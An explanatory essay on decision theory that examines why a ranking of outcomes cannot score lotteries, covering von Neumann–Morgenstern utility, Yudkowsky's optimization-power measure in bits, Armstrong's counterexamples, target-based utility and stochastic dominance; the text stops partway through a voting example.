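# Why ranking outcomes is not enough to score lotteries over them

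## Rankings, utilities and a score in bits

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and what it believes each option would lead to. The agent can be a person, a firm, a chess program or anything else whose behaviour people find it useful to explain by goals. The field's best-known result, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, concerns choices between gambles. A much smaller body of work, mostly by people who think about artificial intelligence, concerns how well the agent achieved its goals after it chose. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed measuring this in bits, the unit of information theory. His measure requires only the agent's order of preference among the possible outcomes and how likely each one was anyway.

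Suppose there are eight possible results, X0 to X7, ordered from worst to best, and all are equally likely if the agent does nothing. If the agent acts and X6 comes about, a natural way to score it is to count the results that are at least as good. There are two, X6 and X7, so the agent hit a target that covers a quarter of the possibilities. Now suppose instead that the most the agent could secure was a coin flip between X7 and X4. This method can't score the coin flip, because it is not one of the eight results in the order. The coin flip is presumably worse than X7 and better than X4, but whether it is better than X5 or X6 depends on information that the order leaves out.

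Some vocabulary makes this precise. An outcome is one complete way for things to turn out, with no uncertainty left in it. A ranking is an ordering of outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed, and it contains nothing about how much better one outcome is than another. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The coin flip is a lottery with probability 1/2 on X4 and 1/2 on X7, and a certain outcome is the special case with probability 1 on a single outcome. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, in such a way that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher average. That average, weighted by probability, is the lottery's expected utility:

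EU(L) = Σ p(x) · u(x), summed over all outcomes x.

The baseline is the probability distribution over outcomes that would hold without the agent's efforts. In the eight-outcome example, each outcome has a baseline probability of 1/8, and X0 to X7 have utilities 0 to 7 unless stated otherwise. With those utilities, the coin flip between X4 and X7 has an expected utility of 5.5, halfway between the utilities of X5 and X6.

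### Order and distance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that numbers can reproduce an agent's ranking of a finite set of options exactly when the agent can compare any two options and its preferences are transitive, so that they never run in a circle. Many sets of numbers will do, because any increasing relabelling preserves the ranking. The labels 0 to 7 put X0 to X7 in the right order, and so do their squares, their square roots, or the numbers 0 to 6 followed by a million. A scale on which only the order means anything is called ordinal. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since they don't show whether the winner was ahead by an inch or a lap.

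An example in the encyclopedia shows that averages on an ordinal scale are meaningless. One pair of options has the ordinal labels 2 and 4, another has 0 and 5, and each option in a pair has probability 1/2. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair seems better. But 5 was only a label for "highest", and replacing it with 10 changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second pair seems better. The same thing happens among the eight outcomes. On the labels 0 to 7, a coin flip between X0 and X7 averages 3.5, which is higher than the 3 for getting X3 for certain. Replacing each label with its square root preserves the ranking, but X3 is now higher, at 1.73 to the coin flip's 1.32.

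A cardinal scale also fixes the ratios of differences. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. The conversion has the form au + b with a greater than 0, which mathematicians call a positive affine transformation. Transforming utilities this way doesn't change the order of lotteries by expected utility, because the average of au + b is a times the average of u, plus b. Other increasing relabellings, such as the square root, reverse the order of some pair of lotteries whenever there are at least three outcomes at different levels. MacDermott (2023) writes in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that only ratios of differences in utility are real.

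### Reading utilities off choices

If the gaps between utilities are real, something about the agent must determine them. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, found it in choices that involve chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains their method with three holidays. Somebody prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok lies between the other two, we offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until they have no preference between the lottery and Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. It is 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

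We can measure the utility of each of the eight outcomes by comparing it with a lottery between X0 and X7. On a scale from 0 to 7, X6 has a utility of 6 if the agent is indifferent between X6 for certain and a lottery with a 6/7 chance of X7 and a 1/7 chance of X0. An agent that would give up X6 only for a lottery with at least a 99% chance of X7 would have a utility for X6 of about 6.93.

The method also shows why only affine changes are allowed. Suppose utility functions u and v both order all lotteries as the agent does. For any outcome x, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Since p depends only on the agent's preferences, u(x) must lie a fraction p of the way from u(worst) to u(best), and v(x) the same fraction of the way from v(worst) to v(best). Eliminating p gives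 v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a = [v(best) − v(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)] is positive.

Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes how economists of the 1930s and 1940s rebuilt their subject on bare preferences, apparently getting rid of utility for good, only for von Neumann and Morgenstern to revive the cardinal kind almost at once. What they revived was narrower than the old idea of utility as an amount of satisfaction. According to the encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, it is cardinal only because it is a linear transformation of the probabilities in lotteries, and it is not cardinal in any other context. Nor does it allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may agree on the order of the three holidays and on the figure of 3/4 while, for one of them, the scale runs from living hell to a dream come true and, for the other, from bad to quite bad. (Lotteries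 are the standard way to cardinal utility but perhaps not the only one: the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a construction by Franz Alt, from 1936, that does without risk.)

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday method assumes that the agent values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries, none of which involves an average.

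1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Offered Bangkok or a coin flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff, it always has an answer.
2. Transitivity: an agent that likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a road to pick up a $10 bill are accepting a minute chance of death for a small gain.
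4. Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it likes "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefers a coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

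Of the four axioms, independence is the main reason a lottery's value is a weighted average, because it lets each outcome contribute an amount that does not depend on what else might have happened. It is also the axiom that people most famously violate. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that the Stanford Encyclopedia presents as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the remaining tickets in either case. Many of the same people now choose the option that pays $2,500. The second choice differs from the first only in that 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under both options now pay nothing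 under both. Independence implies that a change common to both options cannot affect which one is preferred. No utility function fits both answers, because the first requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0) and the second requires the reverse. Whether these answers are irrational or the axiom is wrong is still disputed.

Continuity excludes agents that refuse to make trade-offs between outcomes. For example, an agent might compare lotteries by their chance of the best outcome and look at the other outcomes only to break ties. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence. But with three or more outcomes at different levels, no utility function reproduces them, because no improvement lower down can make up for even the smallest loss at the top. Bauch (2025) shows in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* that, if there are just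 three outcomes and the other axioms hold, continuity follows whenever the agent is indifferent between two different lotteries. The lotteries over three outcomes form a triangle, and under independence the lines of equal preference are straight and parallel, so a single indifference fixes the direction of them all. That direction contains all the cardinal information about the three outcomes beyond their order.

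A ranking of outcomes contains no such trade-off, so agents that share one can disagree about where the coin flip between X4 and X7 belongs. An agent with utilities 0 to 7 places it between X5 and X6. If a second agent has the same utilities except that X7 is worth 20, the coin flip is worth 12, twice as much as X6. If a third agent values X4 at 4 and X5, X6 and X7 at 6.8, 6.9 and 7, the coin flip is worth 5.5, less than X5. All three agents rank X0 to X7 identically, so they would make the same choices whenever every option led to an outcome for certain.

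### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, began from a Toyota Corolla. There are around 10^29 atoms in it, and of all the ways to arrange that many atoms only a minute fraction would make a car, let alone one at least as good as a Corolla. How good a result is, by some order of preference, therefore shows in how few of the possibilities equal or beat it. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which followed a few weeks later, develops the idea. To score an outcome x, collect every outcome that the agent ranks at least as high as x, including x itself. Work out what share of all the possibilities they make up. Then take the reciprocal of that share, and its logarithm to base 2:

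R(x) = log₂ [ 1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x) ] = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

Yudkowsky calls R optimization power. "Rank score" is more literal, since R depends on the agent's preferences only through the ranking. When there are finitely many possibilities, one can count them. More generally, P is the baseline probability, which MacDermott describes as the agent's beliefs about the outcome if it does not act or takes some default action. A score of 2 bits then means the default chance of doing at least this well was 1/4.

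The logarithm keeps the figures manageable. It would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book, Yudkowsky remarks, to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. On the logarithmic scale a one-in-a-million target comes to about 20 bits, and each further bit cuts the remaining probability in half. These are the scores for the eight-outcome example:

| Outcome | Outcomes at least as good | Baseline chance of doing at least this well | Rank score in bits |
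|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X2 | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| X3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |

The agent that reached X6 scores 2 bits. The same method works when some outcomes are tied. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, ranks the results of three coin tosses by the number of heads. There are again eight equally likely results, but only four levels. Three heads score 3 bits, as X7 does. Any result with two heads scores 1 bit, because four of the eight results have two heads or more.

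The rank score is what information theorists call the surprisal, −log₂ P, of the event that things turn out at least this well. It measures how surprised an observer would be if they assumed that nothing was steering towards the agent's goals. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that a highly optimized result is strong evidence of an optimizer. But any result can look impressive if someone picks the ranking afterwards. Thirty tosses of a fair coin always produce some string with a probability of about one in a billion, and a mind that wanted exactly that string would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a claim about what a mind wants is justified only if stating the preferences shortens the total description of what happens by more than the length of the statement.

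A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out a different weakness, which p-values share. The score uses the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the actual one by chance, but evidence for an optimizer depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimizer and without one. If any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there is none, even though results that good occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is sound, and it limits the score's use for detecting agents. It matters less when we already know the agent exists and only want to measure how well it did.

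The score depends heavily on the baseline. Altair imagines a rocket that carries samples home from a distant planet. The baseline could treat the samples as equally likely to end up anywhere in the space around the two planets, or it could include only orbits the rocket has the fuel to reach. The more knowledge the baseline includes, the fewer bits the safe return scores. The score can also change without the agent doing anything. If we add eight outcomes worse than X0 to the example and make all sixteen equally likely, the score of X6 rises from 2 bits to 3.

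For independent systems, the scores add up. If the baseline chance of doing as well as the agent did is 1/4 in one system (2 bits) and 1/8 in another, independent system (3 bits), the chance of doing as well in both is 1/32 (5 bits). This sum is right provided that doing "as well" in the pair means doing as well in each system separately. An agent that trades one system off against the other has more ways to equal its result. For example, if an agent that cares about total utility reaches X6 in each of two copies of the eight-outcome example, its total is 12. Six of the 64 possible pairs have a total of 12 or more, so the pair scores about 3.4 bits, not the 4 bits given by adding the separate scores.

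None of these figures depends on how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott regards that as a defect. Intuitively, reaching the second best of three outcomes is more of an achievement if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, yet with a uniform baseline it scores 0.58 bits either way. Altair disagrees, arguing that utilities are for decisions between probabilistic outcomes and aren't needed to measure optimization. Altair's position is hard to fault as long as every outcome is certain, because the differences in utility MacDermott wants to count show up only in the agent's choices between lotteries.

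The rank score rises by 0.19 bits from X0 to X1 and by a whole bit from X6 to X7, while the utility rises by 1 each time. The sizes of these gaps come from the baseline and the logarithm, so an agent with quite different utilities but the same ranking would get the same scores. The rank score is therefore another increasing relabelling of the ranking, like the squares and square roots above, and the table has no row for the coin flip between X4 and X7. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty from the start. *Optimization* says that anyone who wants to take probabilistic outcomes into account has to know or infer a utility function as well as a ranking, and can then ask how many possible plans have an equal or greater expected utility.

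## Averaging the rank scores of the possible outcomes

The ranking has no place for a lottery, but each of the lottery's outcomes has a place in it, and therefore a rank score. The simplest proposal is to average those scores, weighting each by its probability:

R̄(L) = Σ p(x) · R(x).

Here p(x) is the probability of x given what the agent does, not its baseline probability. X4 scores 1 bit and X7 scores 3, so the coin flip between them scores 2.

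There are two decent reasons to average the rank scores. First, averaging removes the effect of luck, so the score describes the agent's plan rather than one run of it. An agent whose best plan is that coin flip scores 3 bits if X7 comes up and 1 bit if X4 does, although it did the same thing in both cases. Second, averaging fits an analogy with information theory, where the entropy of a random variable is the average surprisal of its values. For this reason, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, wanted a lottery's score to be an average over its outcomes, so that it would relate to the rank score as entropy relates to the information content of a single message.

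### Armstrong's ten trillion

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tested the average in 2012 on the eight-outcome example. The coin flip between X4 and X7 scores 2 bits, the same as getting X6 for certain. With utilities 0 to 7, this tie is slightly wrong because X6 has the higher expected utility. Armstrong made the error enormous by changing two utilities without changing the ranking.

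| Utilities | Expected utility of the coin flip | Utility of X6 | Rank scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 5.5 | 6 | 2 bits each |
| X7 raised to ten trillion | 5,000,000,000,002 | 6 | 2 bits each |
| X7 at ten trillion, X6 at ten trillion minus 1 | 5,000,000,000,002 | 9,999,999,999,999 | 2 bits each |

In the second row, the agent would give up X6 for a one-in-a-billion chance of X7, even if it got X0 otherwise. In the third row, it would give up X6 for a gamble between X7 and X4 only if the chance of X4 was below about one in ten trillion. Although these attitudes to risk are extremely different, X7 is still the best outcome and X6 the second best, each with a baseline probability of 1/8, so no rank score changes.

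The example also rules out every other formula whose only inputs are the outcomes' rank scores and their probabilities, such as the median score or the average of the squared scores. These inputs are the same in all three rows, so any such formula must give the same ranking of the coin flip and X6 in every row. But the agent prefers X6 in the first and third rows and the coin flip in the second, so no such formula can match its preferences in all three.

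### Adding a bit for uncertainty

Armstrong also considered another way of combining the scores, based on a remark by Yudkowsky. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the rank score as negative entropy relative to a preference ordering. Suppose a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to "saved" removes one bit of uncertainty about something the agent cares about. The second law of thermodynamics requires a bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat, but the agent doesn't care about the photon. The rank score is also 1 bit, because "saved" is the better of two equally likely outcomes.

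If the score were an entropy, we could use the standard rule for a system that is in one of two separate conditions, which is to average the entropies of the two conditions and add the entropy of the choice between them. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, so a coin flip between X4 and X7 would score 2 + 1 = 3 bits, the same as X7 for certain. As Armstrong pointed out, this can't be right, because a 50% chance of the best outcome, with something worse otherwise, is not as good as the best outcome for certain.

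The problem is worse when the odds are uneven. A lottery with an 80% chance of X7 and a 20% chance of X4 has an average score of 2.6 bits and an entropy of 0.72 bits. Its total of 3.32 is higher than the 3 bits for a guaranteed X7, so the agent would raise its score by adding a risk of X4. The baseline lottery, which is what happens if the agent does nothing, makes all eight outcomes equally likely. It has an average score of 1.09 bits and an entropy of 3 bits, and its total of 4.09 is higher than that of any certain outcome.

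Subtracting the entropy instead of adding it, as Yudkowsky's comparison with negative entropy may suggest, can rank lotteries wrongly. The coin flip then scores 2 − 1 = 1 bit, the same as X4 for certain, even though it never turns out worse than X4 and yields the best outcome half the time. A 10% chance of X7 and X4 otherwise has an average of 1.2 bits and an entropy of 0.47, so it scores 0.73, and an agent that already had X4 would lower its score by accepting that chance of X7.

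Adding entropy and subtracting it fail for the same reason. A lottery's entropy depends only on its probabilities, so a fair coin flip between X6 and X7 has the same entropy, 1 bit, as one between X0 and X7. An agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms cares about probabilities only because of the outcomes they attach to, and has no separate liking or distaste for uncertainty.

### The hidden utility function

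The plain average fails even without extreme utilities like ten trillion. Suppose the utilities run from 0 to 7. A coin flip between X0 and X7 scores (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 bits, while X5 for certain scores 1.42, even though the flip has an expected utility of 3.5 and X5 has a utility of 5. An agent that chose by average rank score would therefore give up the third best outcome for an even chance of the best and the worst.

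MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give a reversal with only three outcomes, which are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A guaranteed middle outcome scores 0.58 bits and a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes scores 0.79, even though the guaranteed outcome has the higher expected utility (3 rather than 2). A reversal needs at least three outcomes, because with only two, every scale that orders them correctly gives a higher score to a higher chance of the better one.

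This happens because the average uses the formula for expected utility with R(x) in place of u(x). The average rank score is therefore the expected utility of an agent whose utility function is u(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x), and ordering lotteries by it satisfies all four axioms. In the eight-outcome example, the score also rises whenever probability moves from a worse outcome to a better one, so it respects stochastic dominance (if, for every outcome, one lottery gives at least as high a chance as another of doing at least that well, it never scores lower). An agent could coherently have exactly these preferences, but most agents with the same ranking of outcomes have different preferences over lotteries.

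We can find out what the hypothetical agent is like by applying the method of the three holidays, with lotteries between X0 and X7.

| Certain outcome | Equally good chance of X7, with utilities 0 to 7 | Equally good chance of X7, by average rank score | Rank score rescaled to run from 0 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 14% | 6% | 0.45 |
| X2 | 29% | 14% | 0.97 |
| X3 | 43% | 23% | 1.58 |
| X4 | 57% | 33% | 2.33 |
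| X5 | 71% | 47% | 3.30 |
| X6 | 86% | 67% | 4.67 |

The row for X5 explains the reversal. By average rank score, a 47% chance of X7 matches X5, so a 50% chance beats it, but an agent with utilities 0 to 7 would need a 71% chance. The gaps in the last column widen towards the top, with a third of the distance from worst to best lying between X6 and X7, so the hypothetical agent is more willing to gamble than one whose utilities are evenly spaced.

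Averaging rank scores favors gambles more strongly as the number of outcomes grows. Among a million equally likely outcomes, the best scores about 19.9 bits, the middle one scores 1, and the worst scores 0. A lottery with roughly a 5% chance of the best outcome and a 95% chance of the worst therefore has the same average score as getting the middle outcome for certain. Some agents may be indifferent between the two, but their ranking of the outcomes doesn't show whether they are.

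The numbers in the table depend on the baseline. With all eight outcomes equally likely, the coin flip between X4 and X7 ties with X6 at 2 bits. If X7 instead has a baseline probability of 1/4 and X0 never happens by default, with the other six outcomes still at 1/8, X6 scores higher, with 1.42 bits to the coin flip's 1.34. If the baseline probability of X7 is only 1/16 and that of X0 is 3/16, the coin flip scores higher, with 2.60 bits to 2.42. The agent wants the same things in all three cases. What would have happened without the agent may well affect how impressed we should be by its results, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one lottery to the other.

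*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024), a post from the AI Safety Camp research programme, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two agents. One achieves the best outcome with probability 0.5 and the third best with probability 0.5. The other achieves the second best with probability 0.99 and the fourth best with probability 0.01. The ranking alone is not enough to compare them. Averaging the bits makes a comparison possible, but it turns the problem into maximizing an expected reward. Since most interesting environments are uncertain, the post expresses doubt that a purely ordinal idea of optimization is much use.

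The doubt is reasonable, but replacing the ranking with bits doesn't resolve it. In the eight-outcome example, the two agents score 2.21 and 1.99 bits and have expected utilities of 6 and 5.98, so the two measures happen to agree. If the utility of X5 drops from 5 to 4.5, the first agent's expected utility falls to 5.75, below the second agent's, but the bit scores stay the same. Comparing lotteries does require a number for each outcome, as the post argues, but that number has to reflect the outcome's utility.

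### Utility as the chance of beating a benchmark

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) show in *Expected Utility Without Utility* that every von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can be read as a probability, so using a probability as a utility can't be the mistake.

We first rescale the utilities so that the worst outcome has 0 and the best has 1, which the theorem allows. Going up the ranking, u(x) now climbs from 0 to 1. The probability that a random quantity is no higher than x climbs in the same way. We can therefore invent a random outcome V, the benchmark, and choose its probabilities so that the chance of V being no better than x is exactly u(x). If V is independent of the lottery L, then

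EU(L) = Σ p(x) · u(x) = Σ p(x) · P(V is no better than x) = P(L turns out at least as well as V).

An agent that maximizes expected utility also maximizes its chance of matching or beating V. For utilities 0 to 7, V is equally likely to be any of X1 to X7. X6 matches or beats V with probability 6/7, or 0.86. The coin flip between X4 and X7 matches or beats it with probability ½ · 4/7 + ½ · 1, or 0.79. These probabilities are the expected utilities, 6 and 5.5, divided by 7.

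A ranking is enough to tell whether L turns out at least as well as V, but it leaves out how likely V is to be each outcome. Those probabilities are the cardinal part, because the difference in utility between two neighbouring outcomes is the probability that V is the upper one. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call the result "a cardinal measure of an ordinal assessment".

In Armstrong's example, when X7 is worth ten trillion and everything else is worth 6 or less, V is almost certain to be X7. Only X7 can match it, so the agent cares about practically nothing except its chance of X7. Raising X6 to ten trillion minus 1 makes V almost certain to be X6. A guaranteed X6 is then practically sure to match V, while the coin flip falls short half the time.

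What V represents is less clear. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three readings: what the agent thinks would happen if it opted out of the choice, a threshold it needs to reach but does not know exactly, and what it considers fair to expect from the lotteries open to someone in its position. They admit that none of these fully convinces them. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, favour an uncertain target, like that of a firm trying to satisfy customers without knowing precisely what they require. They prove the same equivalence from the axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954, where both the agent's probabilities and its utilities come from its preferences. Choices that obey Savage's axioms therefore cannot show whether the agent is maximizing expected utility or its chance of meeting a target.

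The equivalence depends on V being independent of the lottery. Bordley and LiCalzi illustrate how this can fail with two investments that can both pay the same nominal return, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. The return is worth less under high inflation, so the target should be higher then, and a single utility for that return no longer covers both cases. In *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, Tsetlin and Winkler (2006) also found that the equivalence holds when outcomes differ in a single attribute, such as money, but not always when they differ in several. This second problem doesn't arise for the eight outcomes, because they have one agreed order.

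The average rank score has its own benchmark, which we get by dividing the scores by 3. It is X7 a third of the time, X6 about a fifth of the time and X1 only 6% of the time. Castagnoli and Li Calzi explain risk aversion in choices about money by a pessimistic benchmark, on which the worst outcomes are the most likely. On the benchmark behind the average rank score, the best outcomes are the most likely, so it makes sense to gamble on an excellent result when probably nothing less will be good enough.

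The average rank score is wrong even for an agent whose benchmark is the baseline, which sounds much like the first of the three readings, the value of opting out. The chance that a random draw from the baseline is no better than X0 is 1/8, for X1 it is 2/8, and so on up to 1 for X7. These values are evenly spaced, so this is the agent with utilities 0 to 7. That agent prefers X5 to a coin flip between X0 and X7, but the average rank score ranks the coin flip higher. The rank score uses the right distribution, but it takes a logarithm before averaging, which stretches the top of the scale.

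For the average rank score to order all lotteries as the agent does, R must equal a·u + b for some positive a. This means each extra unit of utility must divide the baseline chance of doing at least that well by the same factor. With utilities 0 to 7, this happens if the baseline gives X0 a probability of 1/2, X1 1/4, X2 1/8 and so on, with 1/128 each for X6 and X7. The rank scores are then 0 to 7 bits, and their average is the expected utility. A baseline could have this shape, which is called geometric, or exponential when outcomes vary continuously. But we can only check whether it does if we know the utilities, and then we could average them directly.

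### Credit for doing nothing

In 2012 Altair also argued that the rank score misses something even when the agent's result is certain. Suppose two agents achieve results of equal utility, with the same baseline chance of doing at least as well, so their rank scores are equal. If some of the better outcomes are far better for the second agent than for the first, the first seems more impressive, because the second missed out on more. If instead some of the worse outcomes are far worse for the second agent, it seems more impressive, because it avoided them.

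Suppose three agents all reach X5, so each scores 1.42 bits. The first has utilities 0 to 7, so the baseline lottery has an expected utility of 3.5 and the agent has improved on it by 1.5. The second has the same utilities except that X7 is worth 7,000. Its baseline lottery is worth about 878, so by settling for 5 it gave up a one-in-eight chance of 7,000. The third differs from the first only in that X0 is worth −7,000. Doing nothing would have been worth about −872, so reaching X5 saved it from a large expected loss.

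By the time of *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair had dropped this approach and relied on the ordering alone, which is enough for comparing one certain result with another. The argument from the two tails also requires comparing the agent's result with what would have happened without the agent. That baseline is a lottery, so even an agent whose own result is certain needs utilities to tell whether it improved on doing nothing.

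Averaging the rank scores does give an answer, because we can score the baseline lottery like any other. With all eight outcomes equally likely, it comes to

(0 + 0.19 + 0.42 + 0.68 + 1 + 1.42 + 2 + 3) / 8 ≈ 1.09 bits.

An agent that does nothing therefore earns slightly more than 1 bit. If it works hard and secures X4 for certain, it earns only 1 bit, although with utilities 0 to 7 its expected utility has risen from 3.5 to 4. The score for doing nothing also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. It is 0.5 bits for two equally likely outcomes and approaches log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits, as their number grows.

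The worst outcome has a rank score of zero and every better outcome has a positive score, so the average is zero only if the worst outcome is certain, as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel observe. This violates their condition that an agent should score zero when it leaves expected utility unchanged.

An obvious fix is to subtract the baseline's average score. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, also from 2023, Altair proposes something close to this, called "counterfactual optimization". It averages how far a system moves up the ordering by default, over a range of starting conditions, and counts only what an agent achieves beyond that. In the eight-outcome example, subtracting 1.09 bits from every score gives zero for doing nothing, 1.91 bits for X7 and 0.91 bits for X6.

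But subtracting the same amount from every score can't change their order, which is why *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* drops the default term from its comparison of agents. All the reversals remain, and some scores now also have the wrong sign. Securing X4 scores −0.09 bits, as if the agent had done harm. Replacing the baseline with a coin flip between X0 and X7 scores 0.41 bits, although both lotteries have an expected utility of 3.5.

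## What the ranking alone can settle

Averaging the rank scores orders every pair of lotteries, including many pairs that the ranking of outcomes leaves open. A more cautious proposal is to compare two lotteries only when everyone who shares the ranking would have to agree about them. For example, they would all have to agree that a coin flip between X4 and X7 is better than getting X4 for certain, whatever their utilities, because the flip never turns out worse and turns out better half the time.

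### Stochastic dominance

To apply the idea to any two lotteries, we go up the ranking and ask, at each outcome, which lottery has the higher chance of doing at least that well. If one lottery's chance is at least as high as the other's every time, it stochastically dominates the other. In symbols, L dominates M if

P(L turns out at least as good as x) ≥ P(M turns out at least as good as x), for every outcome x.

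The full name is first-order stochastic dominance. The second-order and third-order versions settle more comparisons, but they require assumptions about the agent's attitude to risk, which a ranking doesn't include.

These are the chances for some lotteries over the eight outcomes:

| Lottery | X4 or better | X5 or better | X6 or better | X7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between X4 and X7 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
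| X4 for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X5 for certain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X6 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X7 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The coin flip dominates X4, and X7 dominates the coin flip. Neither option dominates when the coin flip is compared with X5 or X6. For example, X5 has the better chance of reaching at least X5, but the coin flip has the better chance of reaching at least X6. This fits the three agents described earlier, who shared one ranking but disagreed about the coin flip. One placed it below X5, one between X5 and X6, and one above X6.

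The last row is more surprising. The coin flip dominates the baseline (its chances of reaching at least X1, X2 and X3 are also higher), so every agent with this ranking would prefer it to doing nothing. But X6 for certain doesn't dominate the baseline, because the baseline includes a one-in-eight chance of X7, and an agent that cared about almost nothing except X7 would prefer to keep that chance. X7 is the only certain outcome that dominates the baseline. So although X6 has a rank score of 2 bits, the ranking alone can't show that an agent which secured X6 improved on the baseline.

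### The theorem

A utility function fits the ranking if it gives better outcomes higher numbers and tied outcomes the same number. If there are finitely many outcomes, L dominates M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's under every utility function that fits the ranking.

The proof rewrites expected utility as a sum over the steps between neighbouring outcomes. Let g₁ be the step in utility from X0 to X1, g₂ the step from X1 to X2, and so on up to g₇. The utility of X3 is u(X0) + g₁ + g₂ + g₃, so each step counts if the outcome is at or above it and otherwise doesn't. Averaging over a lottery L therefore gives

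EU(L) = u(X0) + Σ gₖ · P(L turns out at least as good as Xₖ), summed over k = 1 to 7.

For the coin flip with utilities 0 to 7, the first four steps count for certain and the last three with probability 1/2, which gives the familiar 5.5. Subtracting the same formula for M gives

EU(L) − EU(M) = Σ gₖ · [P(L at least as good as Xₖ) − P(M at least as good as Xₖ)].

If L dominates M, none of the differences in brackets is negative. The steps are positive under any utility function that fits the ranking, so the sum can't be negative either.

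Suppose L does not dominate M. Then at some outcome, say X5, M's chance of doing at least that well is higher than L's by some amount d. Set the step up to X5 at 1 and each of the other six steps at d/10. The step up to X5 contributes −d to L's expected utility minus M's, and the other six contribute at most 0.6d in total. The difference is therefore at most −0.4d, so M has the higher expected utility. This utility function is extreme, since the step up to X5 is much larger than all the others, but it fits the ranking. For a longer list of outcomes, the same argument works if the other steps are made smaller.

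If neither lottery dominates the other, some agents with this ranking prefer the first and others prefer the second, so we can't tell from the ranking alone which one a given agent prefers. Economists usually trace the theorem to Quirk and Saposnik's *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (1962) and Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969). The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* mentions uses of the idea as early as 1932 but dates its wide adoption to 1969–1970.

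The theorem matters in practice when a planner has to choose for people and knows only how they rank the outcomes. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) describes such a planner, who can still tell that one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when the first dominates the second. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) adds that people are often unsure of their own preferences over lotteries and know only how they rank the alternatives.

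Dominance can settle a question whose answer is not obvious. In one of their examples, four people must choose between options a, b, c and d.

- The first is happy with a or c and equally unhappy with b or d.
- The second has the opposite preferences.
- The third likes a and d best, then b, then c.
- The fourth likes b and c best, then a, then d.

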